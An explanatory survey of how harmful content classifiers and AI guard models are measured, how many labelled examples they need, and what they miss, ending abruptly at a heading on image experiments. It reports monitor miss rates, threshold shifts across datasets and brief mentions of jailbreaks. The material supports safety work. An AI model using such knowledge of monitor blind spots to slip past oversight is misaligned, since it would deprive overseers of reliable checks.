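# How much labelled data harmful content classifiers need, and what they miss

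## What harmful content classifiers do and how their errors are counted

A harmful content classifier is a model that labels text, images or conversations as allowed or as breaking a safety policy. Social media companies run these classifiers on users' posts, and AI companies run them on chatbot prompts and replies. Developers train a classifier on labelled examples, which are items that someone has already marked as allowed or forbidden. Labels take time and money to produce, and even a classifier trained on a great many of them misses some harmful content. There is a sizeable literature, partly mathematical and partly based on measurements, on how many labels are enough and why trained classifiers still miss some harm.

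The older use of these classifiers is moderating user posts, which is hard to do at scale without automation. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and the company removed less than 1% of them. A moderation classifier may delete a post outright or send it to a human reviewer.

More recently, harmful content classifiers have been used as guard models, which check the prompts an AI model receives or the replies it gives. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* distinguishes input guards from output guards. An input guard screens the user's prompt before the main model processes it. An output guard screens the reply, and it catches cases where an innocent-looking request produces a harmful answer. Some products use both, and others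 use only one.

### From a written policy to a score

A classifier starts with a written policy on what the platform forbids. People then collect thousands of examples and label each one under that policy, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The text of the policy never enters the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier has to infer the policy from what the forbidden examples have in common and how they differ from the allowed ones. The classifier learns a decision boundary, the surface that separates the inputs it allows from those it forbids.

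OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes the policy as an input alongside the content and reasons about how the policy applies, so the policy can change without retraining the model. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it, and that reasoning over every item is slow and expensive. Internally, OpenAI uses small conventional classifiers to flag content for review, and a reasoning model reviews only the flagged content.

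Most classifiers produce a score rather than a yes-or-no answer. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) presents a typical example, a guard for AI systems that handle both text and images. The guard condenses the request, the reply and any image into a list of numbers, measures how close that list is to stored reference points for safe and for harmful content, and converts the difference into a probability of harm. The operator sets a threshold, and the guard flags whatever scores at or above it.

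### Counting the errors

A classifier can go wrong in two ways. A miss, or false negative, is harmful content that it lets through. A false alarm, or false positive, is allowed content that it flags.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained a classifier on 20,000 reader comments from Civil Comments, a public collection from about 50 news websites, and tested it on 4,000 others. Of the test comments, 316 were toxic and 3,684 were not. The classifier caught 196 of the toxic comments and missed 120. It raised false alarms on 118 of the non-toxic comments and correctly passed the other 3,566. All the usual measures can be calculated from these four counts.

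| Measure | What it counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of harmful items caught | 196 / 316 | 62.0% |
| Miss rate | Share of harmful items missed | 120 / 316 | 38.0% |
| False alarm rate | Share of allowed items flagged | 118 / 3,684 | 3.2% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are harmful | 196 / 314 | 62.4% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 196 / (2 × 196 + 118 + 120) | 62.2% |
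| Accuracy | Share of all items labelled correctly | 3,762 / 4,000 | 94.1% |

The classifier's accuracy was 94% even though it missed 38% of the toxic comments, because most of the comments in the test were harmless. A program that flagged nothing would have scored 92.1% on the same test. F1 avoids this problem because its formula leaves out the 3,566 harmless comments that the classifier correctly passed. The toxic comments it missed were mostly indirect, rhetorical or dependent on context. The harmless comments it flagged tended to be political or emotional and to contain strong words.

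Even when harmful and harmless items are equally common, accuracy doesn't show whether a model mostly flags harmless items or misses harmful ones. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested several language models on the same balanced set of items from seven safety benchmarks. Google's Gemma-2-9B and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini had similar accuracy, at 83% and 85%. But Gemma flagged 27% of the harmless items and missed 7.5% of the harmful ones, whereas gpt-4.1-mini flagged 6% and missed 25%. A children's service would probably choose Gemma because it misses less harmful content, while a forum for crime novelists would probably choose gpt-4.1-mini because it flags less harmless writing.

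Precision depends on how common harmful content is. Suppose the classifier from the Civil Comments test ran on a site where only one comment in a thousand is toxic, with its recall and false alarm rate unchanged. Out of a million comments, it would catch about 620 of the 1,000 toxic ones and flag about 32,000 harmless ones. Precision would fall from 62% to about 2%. Rates on large platforms are similar. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook at 0.07 to 0.08%. A platform that removes posts automatically therefore needs a very low false alarm rate, or a second check before removal.

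Precision also doesn't count misses. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the share of removals that were correct averaged about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026. A company could reach the same figure whether it removed half of the harmful posts or a tenth of them.

All of these measures treat the labels as correct, but the labels also depend on a cut-off. Each comment in the Civil Comments data has a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and Dhara and Sheth counted a comment as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested the effect of changing the cut-off in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. Most of their 79,331 test items had toxicity scores from an automatic tool. When they raised the cut-off for labelling the scored items unsafe from 0.3 to 0.7, the measured recall of one guard, Alibaba's Qwen Guard,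 rose from 71% to 92% and its precision fell from 97% to 34%, even though the guard's decisions stayed the same.

### Moving the threshold

The classifier's threshold is a separate setting that changes its decisions. Lowering it flags more harmful and harmless content, so misses fall and false alarms rise. Raising it does the reverse. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in email screening, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier. A stricter threshold cut the false alarm rate from 4.0% to 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%, so the share of bad emails that got through doubled from 6.2% to 12.5%.

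Error rates can be much higher when the harm is hard to recognise. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* tested guard models on robot instructions in which the harm was implied rather than stated.

In this 2026 paper, thresholds that flagged one or two of 71 harmless instructions (1.4 to 2.8%) missed 50 to 90% of the harmful runs, depending on the guard. Looser thresholds that flagged seven of the 71 (9.9%) missed 13 to 62%. The percentages are rough because there were so few harmless instructions, but the guards clearly missed fewer harmful runs when the thresholds let them flag more harmless instructions.

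With some classifiers, moving the threshold does little to trade one kind of error for the other. Na examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were almost exactly zero or one. Moving the threshold between those values therefore changes very few verdicts. When Na held the false alarm rate to 1%, the guard's recall fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

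The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on how much harm each would do. Artificial Analysis suggests tolerating a few misses in consumer chat and creative tools, and accepting more false alarms in clinical tools and child safety. In early 2025, Meta sought to reduce false alarms by raising the thresholds of its automated systems, switching some systems off and adding layers of review. It estimates that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributes partly to these changes and partly to users sharing more such content.

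Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires more accurate scores, which usually take a better model or more and better labels. Meta says its newer AI systems have reduced both, making 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and finding 10% more violations in its tests. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports these figures in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, along with complaints from Meta employees that the systems handle nuance badly, especially in languages other than English.

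### How many labels the theory requires

In learning theory, the sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of labelled examples needed to bring a classifier's error below a chosen level with a chosen probability. Error here means the share of all items that the classifier gets wrong, counting misses and false alarms equally.

In the simplest case, a developer has a finite list of N candidate classifiers, one of which is perfect, and picks any candidate that makes no mistakes on m random labelled examples. A bad candidate, meaning one with an error rate above ε, classifies a random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε. It classifies all m correctly with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that at least one bad candidate does so is therefore below N·e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to a tolerated risk δ and solving for m shows that ln(N/δ)/ε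 examples are enough to keep the chance of picking a bad candidate below δ.

Real classifiers have adjustable weights, so the list of candidates is infinite and ln N is useless. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, written d, takes its place. It is the largest number of points that the candidates can label in every possible way. A straight line can divide three points in a plane, if they do not lie in a row, in all eight ways. No set of four points allows all sixteen, so lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3. With d in place of ln N, the number of labels needed is of the order

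(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the highest acceptable error and δ the acceptable risk of ending up above it. Steve Hanneke proved that this many examples suffice in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015), which settled a long-standing problem; a matching lower bound dates from 1989. His result needs a carefully designed learning method. For the simple method of picking any candidate that fits the data, the guarantee has an extra factor of ln(1/ε) on d, as Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, recount.

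A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Its VC dimension is the number of features plus one, or 4,097 for a classifier on 4,096 features, a common width for the internal representations of mid-sized language models. For an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the formula gives (4,097 + 3) / 0.05, or about 82,000 labels. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since the formula leaves out a constant factor. Raising the confidence to 99.9999%, which means cutting δ to one in a million, adds only about 200 labels.

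A perfect classifier rarely exists in moderation, because people disagree about borderline comments and the true rule may be too complex for any classifier of the chosen type. In this case, the lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) define ε as the excess error over the best classifier in the class. The factor 1/ε in the bound then becomes 1/ε², and the same linear classifier needs about 1.6 million labels to come within five percentage points of the best one.

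The jump occurs because a single mistake is enough to rule out a candidate only when a perfect classifier exists. Otherwise, the developer has to distinguish, for example, a candidate that errs 20% of the time from one that errs 25% of the time, and the random noise in such estimates shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. Perfectly consistent labels do not generally prevent the jump. Ben-David and colleagues study the case where every item has one fixed correct label but no available classifier reproduces them all. They find that the number of examples needed returns to roughly 1/ε only when any two classifiers in the class disagree on a limited number of possible inputs. Linear classifiers on continuous features do not meet this condition, because two of them can disagree on infinitely many inputs.

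These worst-case figures guarantee success on any data, and the lower bound means only that some data would require that many labels. Ordinary text may need far fewer, particularly if the number of ways it varies (its intrinsic dimension) is much lower than 4,096 features suggest. Measured label needs can also be much smaller. Dhara and Sheth adjusted an entire language model, which is a far more flexible classifier than a linear one, and had an error of 6% after 20,000 labels.

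The bound is too lenient in another respect, because ε counts misses and false alarms together. Only 7.9% of comments in the Civil Comments test were toxic, so a classifier with a 5% error rate could miss 63% of the toxic ones and still meet the target. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 10% through overall error alone, ε would have to be 0.0079, and the linear classifier would need about 520,000 labels instead of 82,000. Rarer harms would require a smaller ε and therefore more labels.

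### When the data change

The bounds also assume that training examples and future items are independent random draws from the same source. Moderation data rarely meet this assumption, because developers choose many of their examples by hand and what people post changes from month to month. A difference between the content a classifier was trained on and the content it is used on is called distribution shift. If the shift is large enough, the guarantee no longer holds, however many labels the developer collected.

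Thresholds have the same problem. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged 2.0 to 3.6% of harmless messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection filtered in the same way. One visible difference was that 46% of the WildChat messages were in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS messages. Reducing the LMSYS rate to 1% required stricter thresholds, which flagged only 0.2 to 0.5% of the WildChat messages. Stricter thresholds also let more harmful content through.

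## How accuracy grows with the number of labelled examples

A learning curve plots a classifier's performance against its number of labelled training examples. In the worst case, even a linear classifier theoretically needs about 82,000 labels to reach 5% error. Measured curves for guard models level off after only a few thousand examples.

### NVIDIA's learning curve

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien of NVIDIA measured how accuracy grows with the number of labelled examples in *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025). They trained Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a guard on random subsets of WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts and chatbot replies labelled for harm. The full training set has 86,759 examples, according to *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025).

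The guard learned from written reasoning as well as labels. For each example, the researchers gave DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, the content, the policy and the correct label, and asked it to explain the label. They filtered out explanations that were rambling or repetitive, or that revealed DeepSeek-R1 had been given the answer. They then trained Llama to write an explanation before giving its verdict.

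They averaged the guard's F1 over nine public tests, five of prompts and four of replies. To see how much the results depended on which examples were chosen, they drew four random subsets of each size and trained a separate model on each. The spread in the table is the standard deviation across those four models. The number of updates follows from the batch size of 32.

| Training examples | Passes over the data | Updates | Average F1 | Spread |
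|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.774 | – |
| 500 | 5 | 78 | 0.746 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 156 | 0.780 | 0.003 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 391 | 0.828 | 0.004 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 781 | 0.840 | 0.005 |
| 86,759 | 5 | 13,556 | 0.841 | – |
| 500 | 50 | 781 | 0.828 | – |

With 500 examples and five passes, the guard did worse than Llama had done with no moderation training. Every model in the main comparison went through its data five times, so a smaller set also meant less training. When the researchers made 50 passes over 500 examples, F1 rose to 0.828 (last row). This suggests that most of the shortfall at 500 examples came from too few updates rather than too few labels.

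In the fairest comparison, which holds the number of training updates at 781, ten times as many labels raised F1 from 0.828 to about 0.84. The full set, 17 times larger again, brought no measurable improvement. In the paper's main results, the guard trained on 5,000 examples scored 0.842 and the guard trained on the full set scored 0.841. Scores from four runs of the full-set guard on the same tests had a standard deviation of 0.002, so the 0.001 difference is noise.

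Sreedhar and colleagues also tested the guards on custom policies absent from their training data, such as one banning tax advice or one allowing slurs in a game. Untrained Llama averaged 0.788 on these tests. The guards scored 0.864 with 500 examples, 0.871 with 5,000 and 0.878 with the full set. Repeated runs of the full-set guard had a standard deviation of 0.013, so the rise from 500 examples to the full set may be due to chance.

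The researchers slightly improved on the results from the full set by training again with extra copies of its hard examples. They had a trained guard model judge each training example four times, and counted an example as hard if the model was right only two or three times. The second round of training raised average F1 on the safety tests from 0.841 to 0.848.

### Whether written reasoning saves labels

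Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that guards trained with reasoning need far fewer examples than guards trained on labels alone. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they report the label-only guard's score only for the full training set, where it was 0.832. A label-only guard might have reached that score with 5,000 examples too. In that case both methods would need the same amount of data, and reasoning would add only about 0.01 to the score.

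An example with an explanation also carries more information than a label alone. DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, wrote the explanations, so the guard was learning partly from that model's judgement. The explanations averaged about 300 tokens (words or word fragments), but they don't have to be that long. With the full set, cutting each one to a single sentence left F1 on the safety tests at 0.841, although the custom-policy score fell to 0.854.

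Comparisons at a single data size give conflicting results on whether reasoning helps. Liu and colleagues added explanations to a mixture of four public datasets, 127,544 examples in all, and trained a guard called GuardReasoner on it. Before further tuning, the eight-billion-weight version averaged 0.833, against 0.675 for a label-only guard trained on the same mixture. This comparison overstates the benefit of reasoning, because a label-only guard trained on the WildGuardMix portion alone scored 0.789. Adding the other 40,000 or so labels lowered the label-only guard's score, mainly because its F1 at recognising refusals fell from 0.877 to 0.566.

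*ThinkGuard* (2025) likewise found that training on written critiques beat training on labels, but *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found no advantage from training on reasoning. It used the same 127,465 examples from the GuardReasoner collection, optimiser and schedule throughout, and changed only whether the model learned to produce labels or reasoning. It repeated every training run with three random seeds, so its null result is less likely to be due to chance.

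The best evidence that explanations reduce the number of labelled examples needed comes from a related task, classifying safety hazards, including hazards in traffic. In *General Hazard Detection* (2026), models trained on 1,500 labelled examples did better when they also received explanations, and about as well as models trained on larger sets without explanations. Nobody has yet published an equivalent test for guard models, comparing training with and without explanations on sets of several sizes.

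### What pretraining contributes

A few hundred labels can raise accuracy substantially because a language model has already learned most of the features a guard needs. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, and it comes to represent topic, tone and whether a passage gives instructions, among other features. It stores these features in its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. Training on the labels then mainly has to identify which features matter under the policy. Llama's score of 0.774 before any moderation training is consistent with this explanation.

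Probes provide more direct evidence. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations while the model stays fixed. If even a linear probe works well, the model must already have computed something close to the distinction between harmful and harmless content.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a large Claude model at Anthropic. The task was to detect prompts seeking help with biological weapons, including prompts disguised by jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards). The paper compared probes with separate classifiers of several sizes, and scored each by how many harmful prompts it caught at false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

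The better probes of the main model's activations did at least as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size, and they needed almost no extra computation. One of them scored every token and took the peak of a running average, so that it could detect a short dangerous passage in a long prompt. A simpler probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest separate classifier, which was 0.6% of the main model's size.

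Retraining only the main model's last layer worked about as well as using a separate classifier a quarter of the main model's size. Retraining two, four, eight or sixteen layers brought no clear gain over retraining one. The partly retrained models also did better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than expected from their results on familiar data, which Cunningham and colleagues attribute to the larger underlying model.

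*ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with public models and data. A small classifier was trained on the last-layer activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B, using about 34,000 prompt-and-reply pairs from WildGuardMix. It averaged 0.793 on prompts and 0.843 on replies, compared with 0.771 and 0.829 for the same Gemma model fully retrained on WildGuardMix. In a test on Llama, however, a five-layer classifier beat a single-layer one by almost five points, so some useful features still had to be computed from the activations.

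Neither study shows that a few hundred labels are enough. Anthropic trained its probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and did not vary that number. Its results show that the features exist before a classifier is trained on labels. The NVIDIA run with 500 examples is better evidence of how few labels a classifier can need to use those features.

The starting model also affects how to interpret other learning curves. *PSRT* (2025) trained on random subsets of 2,500 to 40,000 examples from the GuardReasoner collection and found that 2,500 or 5,000 were generally enough. But it started from GuardReasoner models, which had already learned from the whole collection. The flat curve shows how little data a trained guard model needs to adopt a faster way of working, and is only weak evidence of how much data it takes to build one.

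### Training sets of current guard models

Developers of guard models generally use far more than 5,000 examples. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on the same prompts and chatbot replies in English and Chinese, and listed each guard's training-set size where the developer had disclosed it. The table shows the largest version of each guard with a known training-set size. The GuardReasoner scores come from tests by Liu and colleagues, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

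| Guard model | Year | Starting model | Training examples | F1 on prompts | F1 on replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 2024 | Gemma-2 | 10,500 | 0.605 | 0.579 |
| Llama Guard 1 7B (Meta) | 2023 | Llama-2 | 13,997 | 0.399 | 0.347 |
| WildGuard 7B (Ai2) | 2024 | Mistral-v0.3 | 86,759 | 0.864 | 0.699 |
| GuardReasoner 8B (different tests) | 2025 | Llama-3.1 | 127,544 | 0.811 | 0.812 |
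| Octopus 14B (Alibaba) | 2026 | Qwen-2.5 | 200,000 | 0.826 | 0.825 |
| Nemotron Guard 8B (NVIDIA) | 2025 | Llama-3.1 | 514,617 | 0.860 | 0.808 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 2025 | Qwen-3 | 1.19 million | 0.884 | 0.836 |
| PolyGuard 8B (Carnegie Mellon and Ai2) | 2025 | Qwen-2.5 | 1.91 million | 0.912 | 0.842 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B (Alibaba) | 2026 | Qwen-3 | 2.80 million | 0.883 | 0.861 |

Scores in the table tend to rise with the number of examples, but almost everything else changes too, so the table doesn't show how much of the rise comes from the extra examples. The guards with the smallest training sets are also the oldest and have the weakest starting models. Model size alone can make a large difference. PolyGuard's half-billion-weight version scored 0.835 on prompts, while the larger version, trained on the same 1.91 million examples, scored 0.912.

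The test also suits some guards better than others. Wu and colleagues took their harmful prompts from S-Eval, a dataset that also supplied Octopus's training examples. Google built ShieldGemma to detect four kinds of harm, whereas the test covers nine.

Even the number of examples means different things for different guards. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) notes that developers mix examples from many sources, some of them not public. Each of the 467,273 examples used for *GLiNER Guard* (2026) may carry up to six kinds of label, including tone and intent. For *Xuanwu* (2026), an industrial moderation model, the developers kept only about 70,000 high-quality examples from one collection of 840,000, and a table like this one could reasonably list either number.

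The closest to a controlled comparison is between Qwen3Guard 8B and YuFeng-XGuard 8B, which share a starting model. YuFeng-XGuard was trained on more than twice as many examples and scored 0.025 higher on replies, but did no better on prompts. Wu and colleagues call the link with data size "suggestive rather than causal" because label quality and training details also differed.

### Models that read the policy

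OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies content by reading a written policy, provides a baseline for judging how much labelled examples add. *Performance and baseline evaluations* (OpenAI, 2025) covers a larger and a smaller version of the model, and includes a hard internal test in which a model judges each item under several policies and gets credit only if every verdict is right. The larger version scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. The general-purpose model that the larger version was built on scored 32.5%, and OpenAI's much bigger gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%.

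Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and OpenAI suggests training one for more complex risks. OpenAI publishes no scores for those classifiers, so we can't tell how much better they are or how many labels a classifier needs to match gpt-oss-safeguard.

The NVIDIA guard stopped improving at 5,000 examples, but on public tests it levelled off below gpt-oss-safeguard, so its curve doesn't necessarily mean that tens of thousands of examples are a waste. The smaller version of OpenAI's model scored 0.799 on ToxicChat, a test built from real chatbot prompts, and 0.829 on a moderation test that OpenAI released in 2022. The NVIDIA guard scored 0.750 and 0.791 with 5,000 examples, and 0.725 and 0.793 with the full set.

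A likely reason is that the labels in WildGuardMix follow a different policy from the labels in these tests. OpenAI's model also had the advantage of reading OpenAI's own policies on a test that OpenAI had created. Adding more labels made under the wrong policy can't close such a gap. OpenAI is presumably describing classifiers whose labels match the policy they enforce, and their accuracy may keep improving well beyond 5,000 examples.

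### The shape of the curve

Researchers often summarise a learning curve with the formula

error = a·n^(−b) + c

where n is the number of labelled examples. The constant c is the floor, the error that would remain even with unlimited examples of the same kind. The rest, a·n^(−b), is the part that more examples can remove. The constant a sets how large this part is to begin with, and b sets how quickly it shrinks. Doubling the number of examples multiplies it by 2^(−b).

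Suppose a classifier trained on n labelled examples has an error rate of an^(−b) + c, where a is 1, b is 0.5 and c is 0.05. The error is then 15% with 100 examples, 10% with 400 and 6% with 10,000, and it never falls below 5%. Halving the part of the error above 5% takes four times as many examples, or sixteen times as many if b is 0.25. The worst-case bounds from learning theory have the same shape, with b equal to 1 if the model can learn a perfect classifier and 0.5 if not.

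In principle, a developer can fit the formula to a few small training runs and predict how many labels a project will need. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) did this for chest X-rays, covering 21 conditions and four pretrained models. It fitted power-law curves to runs with fewer than 50 training examples and calculated how many cases each model would need to reach a target score. *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2026) used a logarithmic curve instead, for motion-sensor data. A logarithmic curve predicts that accuracy will rise without limit, so it becomes unreliable far beyond the measured range.

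Such forecasts fail if the small runs differ from the large ones in more than the number of labels. The NVIDIA results are an example. With 1 − F1 as the error and 0.159 as the floor, b is about 0.6 between 500 and 1,000 examples but 1.7 between 1,000 and 2,500. A power law would have the same b throughout. The extra training updates on the larger sets probably account for much of the change in b.

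A stronger starting model can lower the error floor, and so can correcting the test labels. Liu and colleagues asked three people to recheck items that GuardReasoner had apparently got wrong, and showed them its explanations. After the corrections, its F1 on prompts rose from 0.811 to 0.899 without any new training, so some of its apparent errors were mistakes in the labels. The procedure favoured GuardReasoner, though, because the annotators rechecked only its apparent errors. Llama Guard 3 gained just 0.009 from the same corrections.

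### Rare harms and the average

When average F1 levels off, more examples from the same source no longer help much with the typical test item. But a guard that has stopped improving on insults may still improve a lot with more examples of a rarer harm. If that harm makes up one training example in a thousand, a random set of 5,000 contains about five cases of it, and the full WildGuardMix set contains about 87.

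Overall F1 would barely rise if more labels improved a guard's detection of one rare harm. Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmful items, and a guard catches 840 of them and raises 160 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.840. The missed items include the test's only ten examples of the rare harm. If more labels let the guard catch all ten, its miss rate for that harm would drop from 100% to zero, but F1 would rise only to 0.846. That gain of 0.006 is about the same as the spread of 0.005 between NVIDIA's random subsets of 5,000 examples.

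Averaging over several tests can also hide changes on individual tests. Between 5,000 examples and the full set, the NVIDIA guard's score rose from 0.921 to 0.938 on the replies in XSTest, a test of borderline cases, but fell from 0.750 to 0.725 on ToxicChat. On SimpleSafetyTests, which has only 100 prompts, the guard scored a perfect 1.000 with 500 examples, so more examples could not raise its score. None of the nine scores is broken down by kind of harm.

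Adding a different kind of data can improve accuracy even when more of the same kind adds little. Sreedhar and colleagues added 1,080 dialogues in which a chatbot had to stay on an assigned topic, and the guard's average score on custom policies rose from 0.871 to 0.893. Going from 5,000 WildGuardMix examples to the full set had raised that average by only 0.007.

The GuardReasoner experiments support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues list the eight-billion-weight model's scores on prompts for four training sets of increasing size, but the totals show that each of the three smaller sets leaves out one entire source. Without the 27,186 examples from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and chatbot answers, F1 fell from 0.804 to 0.778. Without the 10,798 from NVIDIA's Aegis collection, it fell by only 0.001. If the curve was already flat, dropping a fifth of the examples at random should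 have made almost no difference, so the loss probably came from removing something that only BeaverTails supplied.

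## Intrinsic dimension and what it says about data needs

The worst-case estimate of 82,000 labels assumes that a linear classifier's 4,096 features can all vary independently, but in real data they vary together. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the smallest number of variables that can describe how it varies. For example, a picture of 64 by 64 pixels takes 4,096 numbers to store. But if every picture in a dataset shows the same face, and only the lighting and the two angles of the head change, three variables determine each picture. If harmful text also varies in relatively few ways, that could explain why guard models need fewer labels than the worst-case estimate.

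### Why label needs can grow exponentially

Suppose a developer knows nothing about a policy except that very similar items usually get the same label. The developer could divide the data into cells and label one item in each. Splitting every direction in half gives two cells in one dimension, four in two and eight in three. Ten dimensions give 2^10, or about 1,000 cells, and 40 dimensions give 2^40, or about a trillion. Finer cells raise the count further, to about a million in ten dimensions if each direction is split into four.

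By this count, the 5,000 examples at which NVIDIA's guard levelled off could put one example in each cell of a 12-dimensional space. The full WildGuardMix set would be enough for only four more dimensions.

The number of examples needed does not depend on how many features are stored for each one. Narayanan and Mitter, in *Sample complexity of testing the manifold hypothesis*, proved a similar result for a related task, fitting a smooth curved surface to data. The number of samples their method needs grows exponentially with the dimension of the surface, but does not depend on how many numbers each item takes to store. They also proved that no other method can avoid the exponential growth.

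For classification, the number of labels needed grows exponentially with intrinsic dimension only if the developer assumes very little about the decision boundary. If the data lie in a flat 40-dimensional space and the boundary is flat too, the formula for linear classifiers applies with a VC dimension of 41. Reaching an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence then takes about (41 + 3) / 0.05, or 880 labels. A classifier for 40-dimensional data can therefore need hundreds of labels or a trillion, depending on how complicated the boundary is.

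### Estimating the dimension from neighbours

Researchers usually estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between items. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours within it. On a flat sheet it gives four times as many neighbours, and in m dimensions it gives 2^m times as many. In high dimensions, most of the neighbours within a given radius are therefore almost a full radius away from the central point, at nearly equal distances from it.

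Levina and Bickel, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, turned this into a formula. If T_j is the distance from a point to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from k neighbours is

dimension = (k − 1) / [ln(T_k/T_1) + ln(T_k/T_2) + … + ln(T_k/T_(k−1))]

Suppose a point's three nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3. The two logarithms are ln(1.3/1.0) = 0.262 and ln(1.3/1.2) = 0.080, which add up to 0.342. The estimated dimension is 2 / 0.342, or about 5.8.

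Three neighbours are too few for a reliable answer. Levina and Bickel note that dividing by k − 2 instead of k − 1 removes a bias, which would halve the estimate here to 2.9. With 20 neighbours the two versions differ by only about 6%. In their tests they used 10 to 20 neighbours and averaged the estimates over all the points. For 698 pictures of an artificial face, which varied in lighting and two angles, they estimated 4.3 dimensions. They consider about four reasonable, though only three things varied, because flat pictures of a turning head vary in more complicated ways than the head itself.

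*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) describes the two-nearest-neighbour method, which needs even less information. For each item, it uses only the ratio μ of the distance to the second-nearest neighbour to the distance to the nearest. If the points around each item are evenly spread, the share of items with a ratio above μ is μ^(−d), where d is the dimension. To estimate d, the method calculates every item's ratio, sorts the ratios, and finds the share F of items at or below each one. A plot of −ln(1 − F) against ln μ should be a straight line through the origin with slope d.

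A few extreme ratios can tilt the line badly, so Facco and colleagues leave out the highest 10%. On a 20-dimensional test set with many outliers, this raised the estimate from 6 to 22.

*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives a shortcut for estimating the dimension, which is to divide ln 2 by the natural logarithm of the median ratio. A median ratio of 1.2 gives a dimension of 3.8, 1.072 gives about 10, and 1.017 gives about 40. In high dimensions, a tiny change in the distances therefore changes the estimate a great deal.

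### Why the estimates run low

Both methods assume that a point's neighbours are close enough for the data around it to be evenly spread. In high dimensions that takes an enormous number of points. If 10,000 points are spread evenly over a square, a smaller square that holds one point on average has sides 1% as long. For the same number of points in a 40-dimensional cube, the smaller cube's sides are 79% as long. Even a million points would only reduce this to 71%.

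Even the nearest neighbours are then almost as far away as the other points. The region around each point extends past the edge of the data, so a larger radius brings in fewer new neighbours than the theory predicts. A low dimension also makes the number of neighbours grow slowly, so the estimate comes out too low.

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) reports that both methods underestimate the true dimension, and that the shortfall grows drastically as that dimension rises. But in tests at lower dimensions, up to 20, Facco and colleagues found that their method overestimated the dimension of cubes with hard edges and of bell-shaped data.

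Many researchers treat estimates of intrinsic dimension as lower bounds and compare them across the layers of a neural network. Schulte and Rügamer argue that even these comparisons are invalid. Nearly every standard layer has a limit on how much it can stretch the distance between inputs, and they prove that a layer with this limit cannot raise the dimension of the data. Yet the estimates in published studies usually rise through the early layers, as did their own estimates for three language models. The estimates therefore can't reflect changes in the true dimension, even with a constant bias.

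For language models, the intrinsic dimension is strictly zero, because a finite vocabulary allows only separate, countable inputs, and isolated points have dimension zero. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that estimates of intrinsic dimension instead reflect how evenly the variation is spread across directions.

However, their theorem concerns dimension at infinitely small distances. The need for labels depends on how many directions vary noticeably between real items, and a layer can raise that number by stretching small differences into large ones. Facco and colleagues likewise argue that a useful estimate should count the directions with substantial variation and ignore those with only slight noise. An estimate can still roughly indicate how varied a dataset is, but it is too unreliable to use as the exponent in a cell count.

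### Experiments with images

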